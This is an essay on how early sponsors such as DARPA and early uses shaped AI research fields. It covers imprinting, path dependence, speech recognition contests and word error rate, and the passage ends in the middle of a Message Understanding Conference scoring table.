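# How First Funders and First Uses Shaped Fields of AI Research

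## What imprinting means and how to test for it

Many fields of research in artificial intelligence (AI) began with a single sponsor or a single practical use, such as an agency's need to sort its messages or search its photographs. Choices that suited the first customer can stay in a field's data and methods long after the customer has gone. For example, software that finds names in text looks by default for people, organisations and places, a choice that goes back to a US government meeting in 1993. Most users still start from these categories, though few share the government's original purposes. Sociologists call such a lasting effect imprinting, and economists studying similar cases speak of path dependence. Both terms need care, because it is much easier to notice that an old choice has survived than to show that it survived because of how the field began.

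### Imprinting

The idea goes back to the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe, who asked in 1965 why organisations of one type so often carry the features of the period in which that type first appeared. Stinchcombe's *Social structure and the founding of organizations* (1986), a later version of the essay, starts from the point that founders can use only the social arrangements of their own time. Its example is the urban construction industry. Before the industrial revolution, some European cities already had guild-like bodies of craftsmen, free wage labour and enforceable contracts, and the industry took its structure from them: subcontractors who each practise one craft, a union for each craft, and a contract between builder and customer. This structure lasted into Stinchcombe's own day, both because it still suited the problems of building and because tradition and vested interests supported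 it. Stinchcombe does not choose between these reasons, and in most cases of survival it is hard to say how much each one contributed.

*Imprinting* (2013), Christopher Marquis and András Tilcsik's review of the research that followed, breaks the process into three parts. An organisation goes through a sensitive period, when it is unusually open to influence. During that period it takes on characteristics that reflect its surroundings. It then keeps those characteristics after the surroundings have changed.

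In a field of research, the sensitive period would be the years before people share a task, a body of data and a textbook. The mark is whatever the field took in those years from its first funder or its first use. The first funder is the sponsor that paid for most of the early work. The first use is the practical task on which the field first built its data and measured its success, whoever paid. Persistence is the hardest part to show, because if the sponsor is still paying, an old assumption may survive only because the sponsor still wants it, and imprinting isn't needed to explain that.

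### Path dependence and lock-in

The term "imprinting" describes a lasting early influence but doesn't explain why it lasts. Economists have worked out one mechanism in detail. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, calls a sequence of economic changes path-dependent if events from long before, including chance ones, can have an important influence on the outcome. His example is the QWERTY keyboard. Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, filed a patent application for a typewriter in 1867. Over the next six years he rearranged its keys by trial and error, because the metal arms that carried the letters jammed when struck in quick succession. Mechanics at Remington, the gun maker that took over production in 1873, finished the layout. At the start of the 1880s the United States had perhaps 5,000 QWERTY machines. Rival typewriters without these arms soon appeared, and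 some used an "Ideal" keyboard whose home row held the letters DHIATENSOR, enough to spell over 70 per cent of English words. Yet by the middle of the 1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY, even as the engineering reason for it was disappearing.

David attributes this to touch typing, which arrived late in the 1880s and used the Remington layout from the start. A typewriter was worth more to an office if typists knew its keys, and a typist's training was worth more if offices had matching machines, which David calls technical interrelatedness. Each new user of QWERTY made the whole system cheaper for the next one. Typists could not easily unlearn a layout, but manufacturers could change their keys at little cost, so manufacturers adopted the layout typists knew. The same conditions hold for railways. According to *Path Dependence*, an entry in the EH.Net encyclopedia of economic history,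 new lines nearly always took the gauge of the lines they joined, even where engineers favoured a different one. The result is lock-in, where leaving an established choice costs more than any one person or group will pay.

W. Brian Arthur, an economist and engineer, supplied a simple mathematical model. In Arthur's *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), two technologies compete, and adopters arrive one at a time in random order. Half of them naturally prefer technology A and half prefer B, but each earlier adoption of a technology raises its payoff for whoever comes next. With invented numbers, and with laboratories choosing between two research methods, the payoffs might run like this:

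| | Method A is worth | Method B is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory that leans towards A | 20 + 2 for each earlier adopter of A | 11 + 2 for each earlier adopter of B |
| Laboratory that leans towards B | 11 + 2 for each earlier adopter of A | 20 + 2 for each earlier adopter of B |

At first every laboratory follows its own preference, so A's lead over B rises or falls by one with each choice, like a tally of coin tosses. A laboratory that leans towards B still does better with B by one point when A is four ahead, but once A is five ahead it does better with A by one point, so every later laboratory chooses A. On average, it takes 25 choices for either A or B to get five ahead. One time in sixteen, the first five laboratories all make the same choice and so decide the outcome.

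Suppose a sponsor now pays 10 points to anyone who picks B. At the very start, this is enough to win over the laboratories that lean towards A, and after five adoptions the sponsor can stop paying because B keeps its lead without help. The same offer persuades nobody if A is already 20 ahead. Claims about first funders have roughly this form, in that a modest sum at the right moment can achieve what a large sum cannot achieve later.

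The winner also need not be the better method, even if every laboratory chooses sensibly. Suppose that all laboratories are alike, that A starts at 10 points and gains 1 with each adoption, and that B starts at 8 and gains 3. The first laboratory chooses A because it is worth more. That raises A to 11, so the second laboratory chooses it too, and so on. After ten adoptions A is worth 20. B would have been worth 38 after as many adoptions, but it is still worth 8 because no laboratory has adopted it.

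*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) argues that under increasing returns, where a technology becomes more rewarding as more people use it, lock-in comes sooner or later, and the order in which adopters arrive influences which technology wins. Under diminishing returns, where wider use makes a technology less rewarding, early accidents average out and history hardly matters. So the first thing to ask about a field is whether its methods become more rewarding as more people use them. The model also leaves out several ways to escape lock-in that exist in real research. Its adopters choose once, cannot wait, and need not guess what later adopters will do. Nobody owns either technology, so nobody has an owner's reason to subsidise it. In practice, a laboratory can change methods between papers, and a rich enough funder can pay for a new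 start.

### The case against the keyboard

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed the theory's leading example. David had contrasted QWERTY with a layout that August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented in 1932, and had cited US Navy experiments of the 1940s in which faster typing repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days of full-time work. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, reexamined the typing experiments and other records and found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY is the worse of the two. They also argued that early typing contests had given rival layouts many chances to prove better. In a book version of the essay, they wrote that QWERTY's survival shows it to be "at least among the reasonably fit", though perhaps not the fittest imaginable. Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, goes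 further and finds that QWERTY and its European relatives, such as the French AZERTY, were highly efficient adaptations to the needs and technical problems of their settings.

Liebowitz and Margolis's broader complaint is that the phrase "path dependence" covers claims of very different strength. *Typing Errors* (1996), a version of their case in the magazine *Reason*, accepts that the past influences the future but distinguishes this from the claim that it traps people in choices that no longer make sense. *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995) sorts the claims into three degrees, illustrated by the contest between the VHS and Beta videotape formats. In first-degree path dependence, the outcome depends on history but harms nobody, as would be the case if the two formats were equally good and VHS won by luck. In the second degree, the choice is regrettable but was not an error, as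 would be the case if Beta later proved better but buyers could not have known it. The third degree requires that a better arrangement was both known and feasible, then or now, and that people failed to reach it. Only the third degree means that a market made a mistake, and they think it is rare because a large avoidable loss gives somebody a reason to organise a way out.

David (1997), in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, rejected the scheme as of limited use to historians at best, and misleading about policy. It is still useful in the history of a research field for separating the claim that an early choice explains present practice from the claim that present practice is wrong. Imprinting requires only the first claim. People, organisations and places may be good default categories and still reflect a choice made in 1993. But even the first claim is hard to establish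 when the early choice was reasonably fit, because its merits alone might explain why it survived.

### How a sponsor leaves a mark

In AI research, the counterpart to the typists and their machines is the set of datasets, metrics and benchmarks that researchers share. A dataset is a collection of examples, usually with the right answer attached to each, such as news articles in which somebody has marked every name. A metric is a rule that turns a system's answers into a number. A benchmark combines a fixed task, a dataset and a metric so that researchers can compare systems on equal terms.

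Even a metric that looks neutral can favour some uses over others. Suppose a set of articles contains 50 names, and a program marks 40 stretches of text, 30 of them correctly. Its recall, the share of the names it found, is 60 per cent, and its precision, the share of its marks that are right, is 75 per cent. An intelligence analyst who fears missing a suspect will care about recall, while an editor who has to delete the false alarms will care about precision. Whoever sets up the benchmark decides how to weigh the two, and later competitors are judged by that decision.

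Benchmarks also bring the kind of increasing returns Arthur described. Readers learn more from a new score on a benchmark when more groups have already published scores on it. At first, a group that builds a better dataset has no other group's results to compare with its own.

A sponsor can influence a field through its problem, data, score or people. The problem comes first, and researchers sometimes use the term "problem framing" for what a field takes as its input, output and success. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) records that J.C.R. Licklider, who ran the computing office of the US Defense Department's research agency (known at different times as ARPA and DARPA) in the 1960s, regarded AI as a key to advanced command-and-control systems. The Stanford Research Institute's AI centre, which began work in 1966, aimed at machines that could gather and transmit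 information "in a hostile environment", and built a robot called Shakey for this purpose. Although the framing was military, the work produced general planning methods that lasted, so a result can't be inferred from its sponsor alone.

An agency tends to supply the documents or pictures it already holds, so the field's data will lack whatever the agency's files lack. The score reflects the sponsor's idea of a good result, most directly when the sponsor runs the test itself, as DARPA came to do with its scored contests. People are perhaps the slowest channel of influence and the hardest to trace. *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, by the historian of computing Thomas Haigh in Communications of the ACM, describes the main international AI conference of 1977, held 21 years after the Dartmouth summer workshop that launched the field. Six of the nine invited papers came from three of the field's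 founders (Herbert Simon, Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy), two of Simon's former students, and a student of one of those students. Nearly 1,000 people had registered. Money that trains a few people early can thus shape what a much larger group hears a generation later, though it does not follow that those few passed on the sponsor's aims along with their own.

### Did military money bend science?

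Historians debated sponsors' influence on physics before anyone debated it in AI. In *Behind Quantum Electronics* (1987), Paul Forman held that military funding after the Second World War had redirected American physics. Daniel Kevles replied in *Cold War and Hot Physics* (1990) that there was no undistorted physics to compare with the physics the military paid for. This is a serious objection, because anyone who says that a sponsor redirected a field is also making a claim about where the field would otherwise have gone, which nobody can observe. The objection is weaker against claims about a single choice, because there is sometimes an alternative to compare it with, such as a dataset that a rival group was using at the time or a category that a committee discussed and dropped.

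Haigh points out that military agencies supplied about 80 per cent of all federal research and development money in the United States during the 1950s, and that AI received little compared with projects such as the SAGE air defence network. He is inclined to see AI's founders as "brilliant boondogglers" who diverted a little of this money to their own obsessions. Military funding this widespread cannot by itself explain what was peculiar to AI. It may still have shaped all of computing in the same way, but comparing AI with neighbouring fields would not reveal that.

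The Rockefeller Foundation, a private charity, paid for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that founded the field with a grant of $7,500. ARPA began funding AI on a large scale only after 1962, but it then provided most of the country's support for AI until the 1990s, so it counts here as the first funder. Its early grants carried few conditions. The National Research Council reports that for the first 10 to 15 years researchers such as McCarthy and Minsky could regard their laboratories' work as essentially free of immediate applications. Haigh describes a 1973 law that barred the agency from funding work without a direct military purpose, and its money then came with more conditions. The same funder may therefore influence a field weakly in one decade and strongly in the next, depending on the terms of its grants.

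Researchers also influence funders. In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) collected 7,187 documents from US Defense Department calls for research proposals between 2007 and 2023, and read selected series of them closely. They describe a "mutual enlistment", in which the department draws academics towards its purposes and academics draw the department towards theirs. For example, a 2024 call for a fellowship in "blue sky" research defines basic research as having no specific application in mind, but requires that it relate to long-term national security needs. In the other direction, new techniques appear in the calls shortly after they become prominent in academic work. In one set of revisions to a 2013 social science call, "belief formation" became "belief propagation", the name of an algorithm. The department also changed its position on deep learning,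 the training of many-layered neural networks that now dominates AI. In calls from 2017 and 2018 it dismissed deep learning as fragile, and in several it forbade applicants to use it, but by the early 2020s it was treating AI's advance as inevitable.

That last episode is hard to reconcile with the idea that the field follows the sponsor's lead. But a call describes what an agency hopes to buy, which may differ from what it funds. These calls also date from half a century after the field's founding, so they are better evidence of how a sponsor and a field shape each other than of what happened in any sensitive period.

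Patent records allow something closer to a measurement. In *The direction of technical change in AI and the trajectory effects of government funding*, Iori, Martinelli and Mina (2021) used citations to link 114,670 American AI patents granted between 1976 and 2019, and estimated how much each one influenced later chains of invention. Government bodies held 929 of a slightly larger initial set, and 3,597 patents acknowledged government funding; the Defense Department was the main backer in both groups. These patents strongly influenced the direction of later work, especially in the early phases, and the effect weakened as private incentives took over. The result held after statistical controls for the possibility that governments simply pick promising areas. This pattern is consistent with young fields being easier to influence. However, it cannot show what was passed on, because a chain of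 citations looks the same whether later inventors inherited a sponsor's assumption or just a useful device.

### Four questions

Totals of money and counts of patents do not settle whether a particular assumption is an imprint. For that, one has to take the assumption by itself and ask:

1. Did the sponsor or the first use demonstrably set it?
2. Did it persist after they left?
3. Was an alternative available?
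4. Does another cause explain it as well?

The QWERTY keyboard does well on the first three questions. According to David, jamming typebars led Sholes to rearrange the keys, and the layout outlived the typebars by decades. Buyers in the 1880s had an alternative, a machine with DHIATENSOR on its home row. The keyboard does less well on the fourth question, because if Kay is right that the layout served its users well, merit explains its survival about as well as history does.

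In a research field, answering the first question requires documents such as meeting minutes, a call for proposals, or the instructions given to the people who labelled the data. Proof of payment isn't enough, because a grant may go to people who had already made up their minds. In the second question, "left" can mean that the sponsor stopped paying or that most users now have some other purpose. The test doesn't work if a new sponsor has the same needs as the old one. An alternative counts only if researchers at the time knew about it and could have afforded it, because otherwise they had no real choice.

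Besides imprinting, the usual explanations for a field's assumption are that it works, that it is cheap, that a later industry wanted the same thing, or that researchers liked it for their own reasons. The most useful evidence against these explanations comes from groups that worked on the same problem without the sponsor's data or money. If those groups independently made the same choice, the sponsor probably did not matter much. If they chose differently and switched only when they needed to compare their scores with everyone else's, the case for an imprint is much stronger.

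## Speech recognition: from open grants to scored contests

Speech recognition, the conversion of recorded speech into text, is a good first case because one sponsor funded it in two different ways. In the 1960s ARPA picked AI researchers to fund, a few of whom worked on speech, and largely let them choose their own problems. From the late 1980s the agency, by then called DARPA, set the problem itself and ranked competing teams by how many words their systems got wrong. Comparing the two periods helps separate the influence of a sponsor's money from the influence of its tests.

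### Grants to people

Licklider's principle at ARPA was "Fund people, not projects!" In 1963 the agency gave MIT $2.2 million, much of which went to Minsky. For many years after that, the leading groups at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon received two or three million dollars a year, according to Koch and Peterson's *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024), a sociological history of AI research.

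Edward Feigenbaum, a former student of Herbert Simon, described receiving this kind of funding in Aspray's *An Interview with Edward Feigenbaum* (1989). Licklider came to see him at Berkeley, where he was a little-known assistant professor, probably on the advice of Simon and Simon's colleague Allen Newell. Feigenbaum's proposals to ARPA were "little more than a handshake", briefly stating what he thought was important and roughly how he would pursue it. Nobody objected if he switched halfway through a year to a problem that had become more interesting. When his first results looked good, Licklider told him to double his budget. The National Science Foundation, a civilian agency, typically gave $25,000 to $35,000 at the time, too little to build a large experimental system.

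ARPA was a military agency, and by the early 1970s researchers had to explain how their work would help the armed forces. Feigenbaum recalled, in a passage that Koch and Peterson quote, that what they all knew about the military "could be put in a thimble". ARPA's staff found the researchers' attempts silly, so they wrote the military justifications themselves and attached them to the proposals on the way to the agency's front office. Stanford's own copies lacked these passages, and Feigenbaum thought that only students who later requested the files under the Freedom of Information Act ever saw them. He told Aspray that in the mid-1960s the staff had commented on proposals but had not helped to write them, so the practice seems to have grown with the pressure on the agency.

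A historian who found only the front office's copies could easily conclude that Stanford was doing military research, when the text shows what the staff thought would satisfy their superiors. Stanford's copies could wrongly suggest that the sponsor had no military aims. The defence department's calls for proposals, which Widder and colleagues studied, are safer evidence on this point, since applicants read a call before they decide what to propose.

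Feigenbaum was speaking roughly 20 years after the events, and he was one of the researchers ARPA had favoured. He conceded that ARPA looked highly political to outsiders, with an "in" group made up of the students of a few senior figures. Those insiders also advised the agency, whose principal investigators met for several days at a time and helped the staff plan the next year or two of projects. In this period ARPA probably influenced who did AI research much more than what they counted as success.

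### Pierce's complaint

The demand for stricter tests came from outside this circle. John Pierce, a senior executive at Bell Labs, led a committee whose 1966 report to the National Academy of Sciences was politely pessimistic about machine translation. In 1969 Pierce wrote a much ruder letter to an acoustics journal about speech recognition, comparing the field's attraction for funders to that of "schemes for turning water into gasoline". Pierce's more serious complaint, about method, was that the work was "an experience, not an experiment". Researchers built elaborate programs that did very little or failed for obscure reasons, and nobody learned anything definite from them.

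Koch and Peterson hold that this criticism largely ended interest in funding the field from 1970 to 1986, apart from one last attempt in the early 1970s with systems built on hand-written rules. But that attempt also included a system based on statistics. *DARPA's Role in Machine Learning* (Alspector and Dietterich, 2020) describes a five-year programme that ARPA launched in 1971 with numerical targets. A system had to handle connected speech from many speakers, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words, and make fewer than 10 per cent "semantic errors" (errors about what the speaker meant). One team at Carnegie Mellon built Hearsay, which combined several sources of knowledge about language to interpret each sentence. Another, James Baker and Raj Reddy, built Dragon, which relied on statistics learned from recordings. A successor called Harpy combined Dragon's approach with some ideas from Hearsay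 and beat the targets in time, though under easy conditions, with five fixed speakers and a narrow range of possible sentences.

Speech research therefore had both measurable goals and statistical methods well before the contests of the 1980s. Pierce's letter cannot fully explain the gap in funding, because ARPA started its programme two years after the letter. It then stopped funding such work for about a decade, even though Harpy had met the goals. The agency's leadership may have been part of the reason. Feigenbaum remembered George Heilmeier, who directed ARPA in the mid-1970s, as "quite harsh on AI".

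### The contest of 1987

By the mid-1980s, many of the companies and laboratories that had promised intelligent machines were in trouble, and DARPA's staff had little way to tell good work from bad. According to an official history that Koch and Peterson cite, the grantees had a code of silence about one another's failures. A programme manager had to judge progress from signs such as "body language, perspiration, and nervousness" at meetings.

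In 1985 Allen Sears, a programme manager with a small budget for speech, proposed a competition instead. Teams would transcribe recordings they had not heard before. The team with the most accurate system would win the grant, but every team would have to explain its methods. Charles Wayne, who had just come to DARPA from the National Security Agency, the US agency that intercepts foreign communications, organised the first round in 1987. In Koch and Peterson's account, a rule-based system from Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon competed against a statistical system from the research company BBN Technologies. BBN won narrowly, to everyone's surprise. Five more teams joined the following year, and the statistical approach won decisively.

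BBN's system was a hidden Markov model, which treats speech as the audible result of a hidden sequence of states, such as the successive sounds in a word. From transcribed recordings, the system estimates how likely each state is to follow another, and how likely each is to produce a particular stretch of audio. To transcribe a new recording, it searches for the words that give the highest value of

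P(recording | words) × P(words),

which is the probability of the recording if somebody said those words, multiplied by the probability that anybody would say them. Suppose, with invented figures, that the sound fits "grey day" with a probability of 0.03 and "grade A" with a probability of 0.02. In a conversation about eggs, "grade A" might have a prior probability of 0.005 and "grey day" only 0.001. The products are 0.0001 and 0.00003, so the system writes "grade A", although nobody has given it a rule about eggs.

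Koch and Peterson's account of the contest needs some checking because one of their sources, John Makhoul, was a lead scientist on the winning system. He told them that linguists had previously dismissed hidden Markov models as "dumb engineering". Kenneth Church and Mark Liberman, who both took part in the turn to statistics, don't describe a 1987 contest in *The Future of Computational Linguistics* (2021) and explain the change differently. They write that researchers studying language by computer had worn themselves out on problems that were too hard, and that large amounts of data were becoming available, so researchers turned to simpler problems that the data could help with. They found that very few papers at the field's main conference were statistical in 1990, but nearly all were a decade later.

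The two accounts are partly compatible, because Church and Liberman are writing mostly about text, where the change came a little later than in speech, and Liberman has elsewhere credited Wayne's tests with bringing American speech funding back in 1986. But the story of an upset victory over the rule-makers is too simple. The contests more likely settled an argument that was already under way, by giving everyone a public reason to change sides. Reddy had helped to build a statistical recogniser more than a decade before his group supposedly lost to one. IBM's speech researchers also favoured statistics, and joked that their system improved whenever they fired a linguist. Speech Technology Magazine's *What's New in Government-sponsored Speech Recognition Research* traces the method itself to government-sponsored research on codes in the 1960s. The two approaches could also be combined. SRI's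 *75 Years of Innovation* describes a 1989 recogniser, DECIPHER, whose builders looked for ways to put linguistic knowledge into a hidden Markov model.

### How the common task method works

DARPA turned the competition into a standard way of running research, usually called the common task method. One round goes roughly like this:

1. The sponsor picks a problem and cuts out of it a task small enough to measure, such as transcribing newspaper articles that people read aloud.
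2. Contractors collect recordings, and human transcribers type out every word.
3. Each team receives a large share of the recordings with their transcripts and uses them to build its system.
4. The organisers hold back the rest as a hidden test set. When the test begins, the teams receive these recordings without the transcripts and return their systems' output.
5. A neutral body, usually the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), scores every entry by the same rule.
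6. The teams meet, compare scores and explain their methods, and the sponsor sets the next task.

For speech, the rule in the fifth step is the word error rate. A scoring program lines up the system's transcript with the human one so as to need the fewest corrections. It counts substitutions (a wrong word in place of the right one), deletions (a missing word) and insertions (an extra word), and divides the total by the number of words spoken:

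word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words spoken

Suppose an officer gives a ten-word order, "do not move the trucks before the bridge is clear", and three systems transcribe it.

| System's transcript | Errors | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| do not move the trucks before a bridge is clear | 1 substitution | 1/10 = 10% |
| do move the trucks before the bridge is clear | 1 deletion | 1/10 = 10% |
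| do not move trucks before the fridge is all clear | 1 deletion, 1 substitution, 1 insertion | 3/10 = 30% |

The first transcript is harmless and the second reverses the meaning of the order, yet they receive the same score. The third scores three times as badly as the second, although a reader could probably still work out what to do. Koch and Peterson report that researchers regarded word accuracy as a crude measure because it ignored meaning and a word's importance in its sentence.

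ARPA had earlier used an alternative to counting wrong words. Its 1971 programme limited semantic errors, so losing the word "not" would have counted against a system, but confusing "the" with "a" would not. That kind of score is practical when people ask a machine a limited range of questions, because a judge can check whether it understood the request. It is much harder to apply to an hour of conversation on any subject. Counting wrong words requires only a correct transcript, and a computer can repeat the count as often as needed.

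### The case for the contests

Scored tests addressed Pierce's complaint. A program written around a few prepared examples would do badly on new recordings, and an outside body would publish the result. Funders no longer had to trust a demonstration, and they could show error rates falling from year to year when they asked for more money. After Pierce's letter, this may have been the only kind of speech recognition programme the government would have funded.

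Researchers disliked the scored tests at first. One of Liberman's colleagues complained that it was like being back in first grade. But people who had objected to two official tests a year were soon scoring their own systems every hour, because automatic scoring let them see at once whether a change had helped. The method also opened the field to outsiders with good systems, who did not need to have studied under Newell or Minsky. DARPA invited industrial laboratories to compete with universities, and groups without DARPA money began to take part so that they could use the data and compare their systems with others.

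The people who ran the method make the strongest claims for it. In the summary of their history of the language programmes, published in the magazine of AAAI, an association of AI researchers, Liberman and Wayne credit DARPA's clear numerical objectives, its steady funding over several years, and the common task method. They also mention growing collections of data and rapidly increasing computing power, which would have helped under almost any system of funding. No comparable country or agency ran the same research without contests, so it is impossible to say how much of the progress the contests caused. It is much easier to accept that they made progress visible.

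A hidden test set also protects against only some kinds of self-deception. Church and Liberman point out that the test recordings usually come from the same source as the training recordings, so a system can score much better than it performs for real users, who do unexpected things. A contest can therefore accurately measure performance on a task that differs from the one its sponsor needs.

### From one score to one method

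Koch and Peterson go further, arguing that scoring the contests by accuracy alone prepared the way for deep learning's dominance. They conducted 45 long interviews with people in universities, companies and government, including programme managers who had introduced the tests. They also read archives, including Feigenbaum's papers at Stanford, and searched 90,000 papers from 14 leading AI venues between 1993 and 2018 to estimate how quickly papers on each of five approaches appeared.

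Koch and Peterson argue that early AI had too many standards for judging theories. Some researchers wanted programs that resembled the brain, while others cared about logic or simplicity, and no result could settle disputes between them. The contests replaced these standards with predictive accuracy. This let researchers make progress without agreeing on a theory, but it gave no credit for other virtues, such as needing little data or being easy to explain. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin. It resembled a design from 1989, but it had 60 million adjustable numbers, compared with about 10,000 in the older network, and ran on graphics processors. Together these let it learn from far more images. Scores then kept improving as networks grew larger. In Koch and Peterson's counts, papers on deep learning began to increase rapidly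 in 2013, while papers on the other approaches stayed level even though the field was growing fast.

The decline of the learning curve supports the idea that the choice of score mattered. Early machine-learning papers often included this graph of accuracy against the number of training examples. It gave researchers a way to reward a method that learned from 100 examples over a slightly more accurate one that needed 10,000. According to Koch and Peterson, tables that report only accuracy have largely replaced these curves.

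The timing fits this argument less well, because by Koch and Peterson's own account accuracy scores dominated for about 25 years before 2012 while many different methods flourished. The contests therefore cannot have been enough by themselves to produce a single dominant method, and large datasets and cheap graphics processors explain much of what happened next. Koch and Peterson allow for these other causes. A later version of their paper, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, describes benchmarking and deep learning as an "intricate symbiosis", because the tests favoured deep learning and its opaque results were hard to judge in any other way. The paper counts begin in 1993, too late to measure the change of the 1980s, so that part of the argument depends on interviews and documents.

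DARPA also helped neural networks more directly. Alspector and Dietterich, who wrote with the agency's support, trace its backing to a study in 1987, an eight-year programme that began the next year, and a deep learning programme in 2009. So even if a sponsor favoured deep learning, some of the effect may have come through ordinary grants. Still, Church and Liberman, who are critical of the present fashion, agree that shared benchmarks helped deep networks. They report that the community had been slow to see the merits of such networks because it had no way to check whether they were a good idea.

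Some researchers in neighbouring fields remember a history of cycles rather than a direct path from contests to a single method. For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 people who work on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. The interviewees described recurring patterns, but also recent, unprecedented changes, including in the culture around benchmarks and in shared software. Church and Liberman likewise describe swings between rules and data since the 1950s. If they are right, the present concentration on deep learning could pass as earlier fashions did. Benchmarks might easily survive such a change, since they do not specify how a system should work.

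### What stayed and what changed

Switchboard, the best-known dataset from DARPA's speech programmes, shows how a sponsor's needs can shape a test. Texas Instruments collected it for DARPA around 1990, recording about 2,500 telephone conversations between some 500 Americans. *History of DARPA speech recognition benchmark*, a NIST chart of error rates from 1988 onwards, places Switchboard in a series of increasingly natural tasks, after tests that used sentences read aloud and questions about air travel. Telephone companies had reasons to want such data, and so did an agency that listened to calls.

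By 2002 the intelligence purpose was explicit. In *Human Language Technology*, a talk that year, Wayne presented DARPA's speech and translation programmes as support for "Total Information Awareness", the goal of the office that ran them. The government had far more foreign broadcasts and telephone calls than its few linguists could listen to. The EARS programme was meant to turn speech into text so that machines could pick out the conversations that interested an analyst. On unclassified tests, systems still got 15 to 30 per cent of words wrong in broadcasts and 25 to 50 per cent in conversations. Wayne wanted error rates of 5 to 10 per cent within five years, in English, Chinese and Arabic. He said that work on Arabic had sped up after September 11, 2001.

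As a programme manager speaking in public, Wayne had the same reason to stress military uses as the staff who once wrote Feigenbaum's justifications. But his talk is better evidence than those justifications, because the purpose he described matches the programme's languages, recordings and targets. Given that purpose, the survival of telephone tests until 2002 is not evidence of an imprint, because the original sponsor was still paying and still needed them.

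The government lost influence once companies took the lead, and some of its preferences faded too. Church, who later directed language research at the Chinese company Baidu, told Koch and Peterson that "NIST no longer matters". The government's translation programmes had mostly worked into English, because analysts wanted to read what foreigners wrote, while Microsoft had reason to translate out of English to sell products abroad. Yet Microsoft still used the old telephone test. In 2016 its researchers announced that their system had matched professional transcribers on Switchboard conversations, with both getting about 6 per cent of the words wrong. Microsoft had no obvious need for calls between strangers recorded a quarter of a century earlier, except that everyone else had published scores on them.

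Newer tests have moved away from telephone speech. *Twenty Five Years of Evolution in Speech and Language Processing* (2023) describes recognition as accurate enough for wide adoption when the microphone is close to the speaker's mouth, as it is when people talk to their phones. In 2025 a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used recordings of audiobooks, meetings and companies' earnings calls, but still ranked systems by their average word error rate. The measure persists partly because DARPA's contests used it, but also because it is easy to compute and suits dictation about as well as it suited intelligence work. The contest format is stronger evidence of DARPA's lasting influence. DARPA soon extended it to written text in the Message Understanding Conferences, and companies with no military customers now organise much of their research around shared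 data and a public ranking.

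## Information extraction: naval messages, terrorism reports and the named entity

Information extraction is the task of filling in a form from a text. For example, a program reads a news report about a kidnapping and enters the date, place, victim and kidnappers in a prepared form, so that an analyst can search thousands of such forms as a database. In *FASTUS*, Hobbs, Appelt and colleagues (1992) contrasted this with understanding a text, because an extraction program can ignore the writer's aims, shades of meaning and most of the text itself.

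In information extraction, somebody had to decide in advance which slots the form contained, so the sponsor could choose which facts counted as answers as well as the texts. DARPA chose the recordings for speech recognition, but there the right answer was whatever the speaker had said.

### From ships to terrorism

In 1987 the Naval Ocean Systems Center in San Diego started the Message Understanding Conferences, with DARPA's support, to encourage research on the automatic analysis of military messages. The conferences used the common task method, with hand-completed forms as the answer key. In *Message Understanding Conference-6*, Ralph Grishman and Beth Sundheim (1996) credit these tests with largely shaping research on information extraction. Neither was neutral, since Sundheim organised the tests and Grishman competed in them.

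The first two rounds used naval messages about sightings of ships and clashes with hostile forces. Sundheim and Chinchor (1993) report in *Survey of the Message Understanding Conferences* that in 1987 six groups worked from ten messages and were tested on two, with no agreed output format and no scoring. In 1989 eight systems filled in a form with 10 slots for details such as the type of event, who was responsible, when and where it happened, and its effect. The final test contained only five messages.

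For the 1991 round, the organisers took articles from the Foreign Broadcast Information Service, a US government service that collected and translated foreign news. They searched its database for articles that contained both the name of one of nine Latin American countries and a word such as "bomb", "kidnap" or "shoot" (Sundheim, 1991, *Overview of the Third Message Understanding Evaluation and Conference*). They kept 1,300 articles for training and over 300 for testing. About half turned out to be irrelevant, including some that mentioned a "social explosion". DARPA gave money to about two-thirds of the participating groups.

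The 1991 form had 18 slots, including ones for the perpetrators, the targets, the weapon and the effect on each target. In 1992 the organisers kept the subject and raised the number to 24. The 1993 round was part of TIPSTER, a government research programme on finding documents and extracting information from them. It moved to business news, with one task on joint ventures between companies and another on making microchips, each in English and Japanese. The joint-venture task had 47 slots spread over 11 linked forms, and its instructions ran to more than 40 pages. According to Sundheim (1993), in *The Message Understanding Conferences*, the government included extraction in TIPSTER largely because the early systems showed promise, and TIPSTER then adopted the conferences' format.

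The 1991 rules are good documentary evidence that the first use determined what counted as an answer. In the *Evaluation Task Description*, the organisers quoted a definition of terrorism as violence by "an illegal, subnational, clandestine group", then widened it to include attacks on civilians by soldiers or police, under the heading "state-sponsored violence". A guerrilla attack on the country's own soldiers did not count unless it also affected civilians. If an article named no culprit, the organisers presumed a possible terrorist act as long as the incident was of a listed type and the target was not purely military. Sundheim explained that a system should fill in forms only for incidents that would interest a "terrorism news analyst".

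The slots are weaker evidence of military influence. In 1993 HURIDOCS, a human rights documentation network, published standard formats for recording abuses, with fields for the event, the victim, the perpetrator, the source and any intervention by an agency (HRDAG, *Definition of Database Design Standards*, 1994). HURIDOCS had very different aims from the military sponsor but used some of the same slots, presumably because anyone who records violence wants to know who did what to whom. The sponsor's influence is clearer in the choice of violence as the subject and in the rules about whose violence counted.

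### Filling in and scoring a form

Suppose that a system receives this invented report from Lima, dated 12 March 1990:

> Two masked men set off a bomb outside a bank in the Miraflores neighbourhood yesterday, damaging the building and injuring a guard, Juan Rojas. Police blamed the Red Dawn Front.

The table gives the 18 slots of the 1991 form, slightly simplified, with the correct entries and those of an imaginary system.

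| Slot | Correct entry | System's entry | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Form number | 1 | 1 | not counted here |
| 2. Date | 11 March 1990 | 12 March 1990 | wrong |
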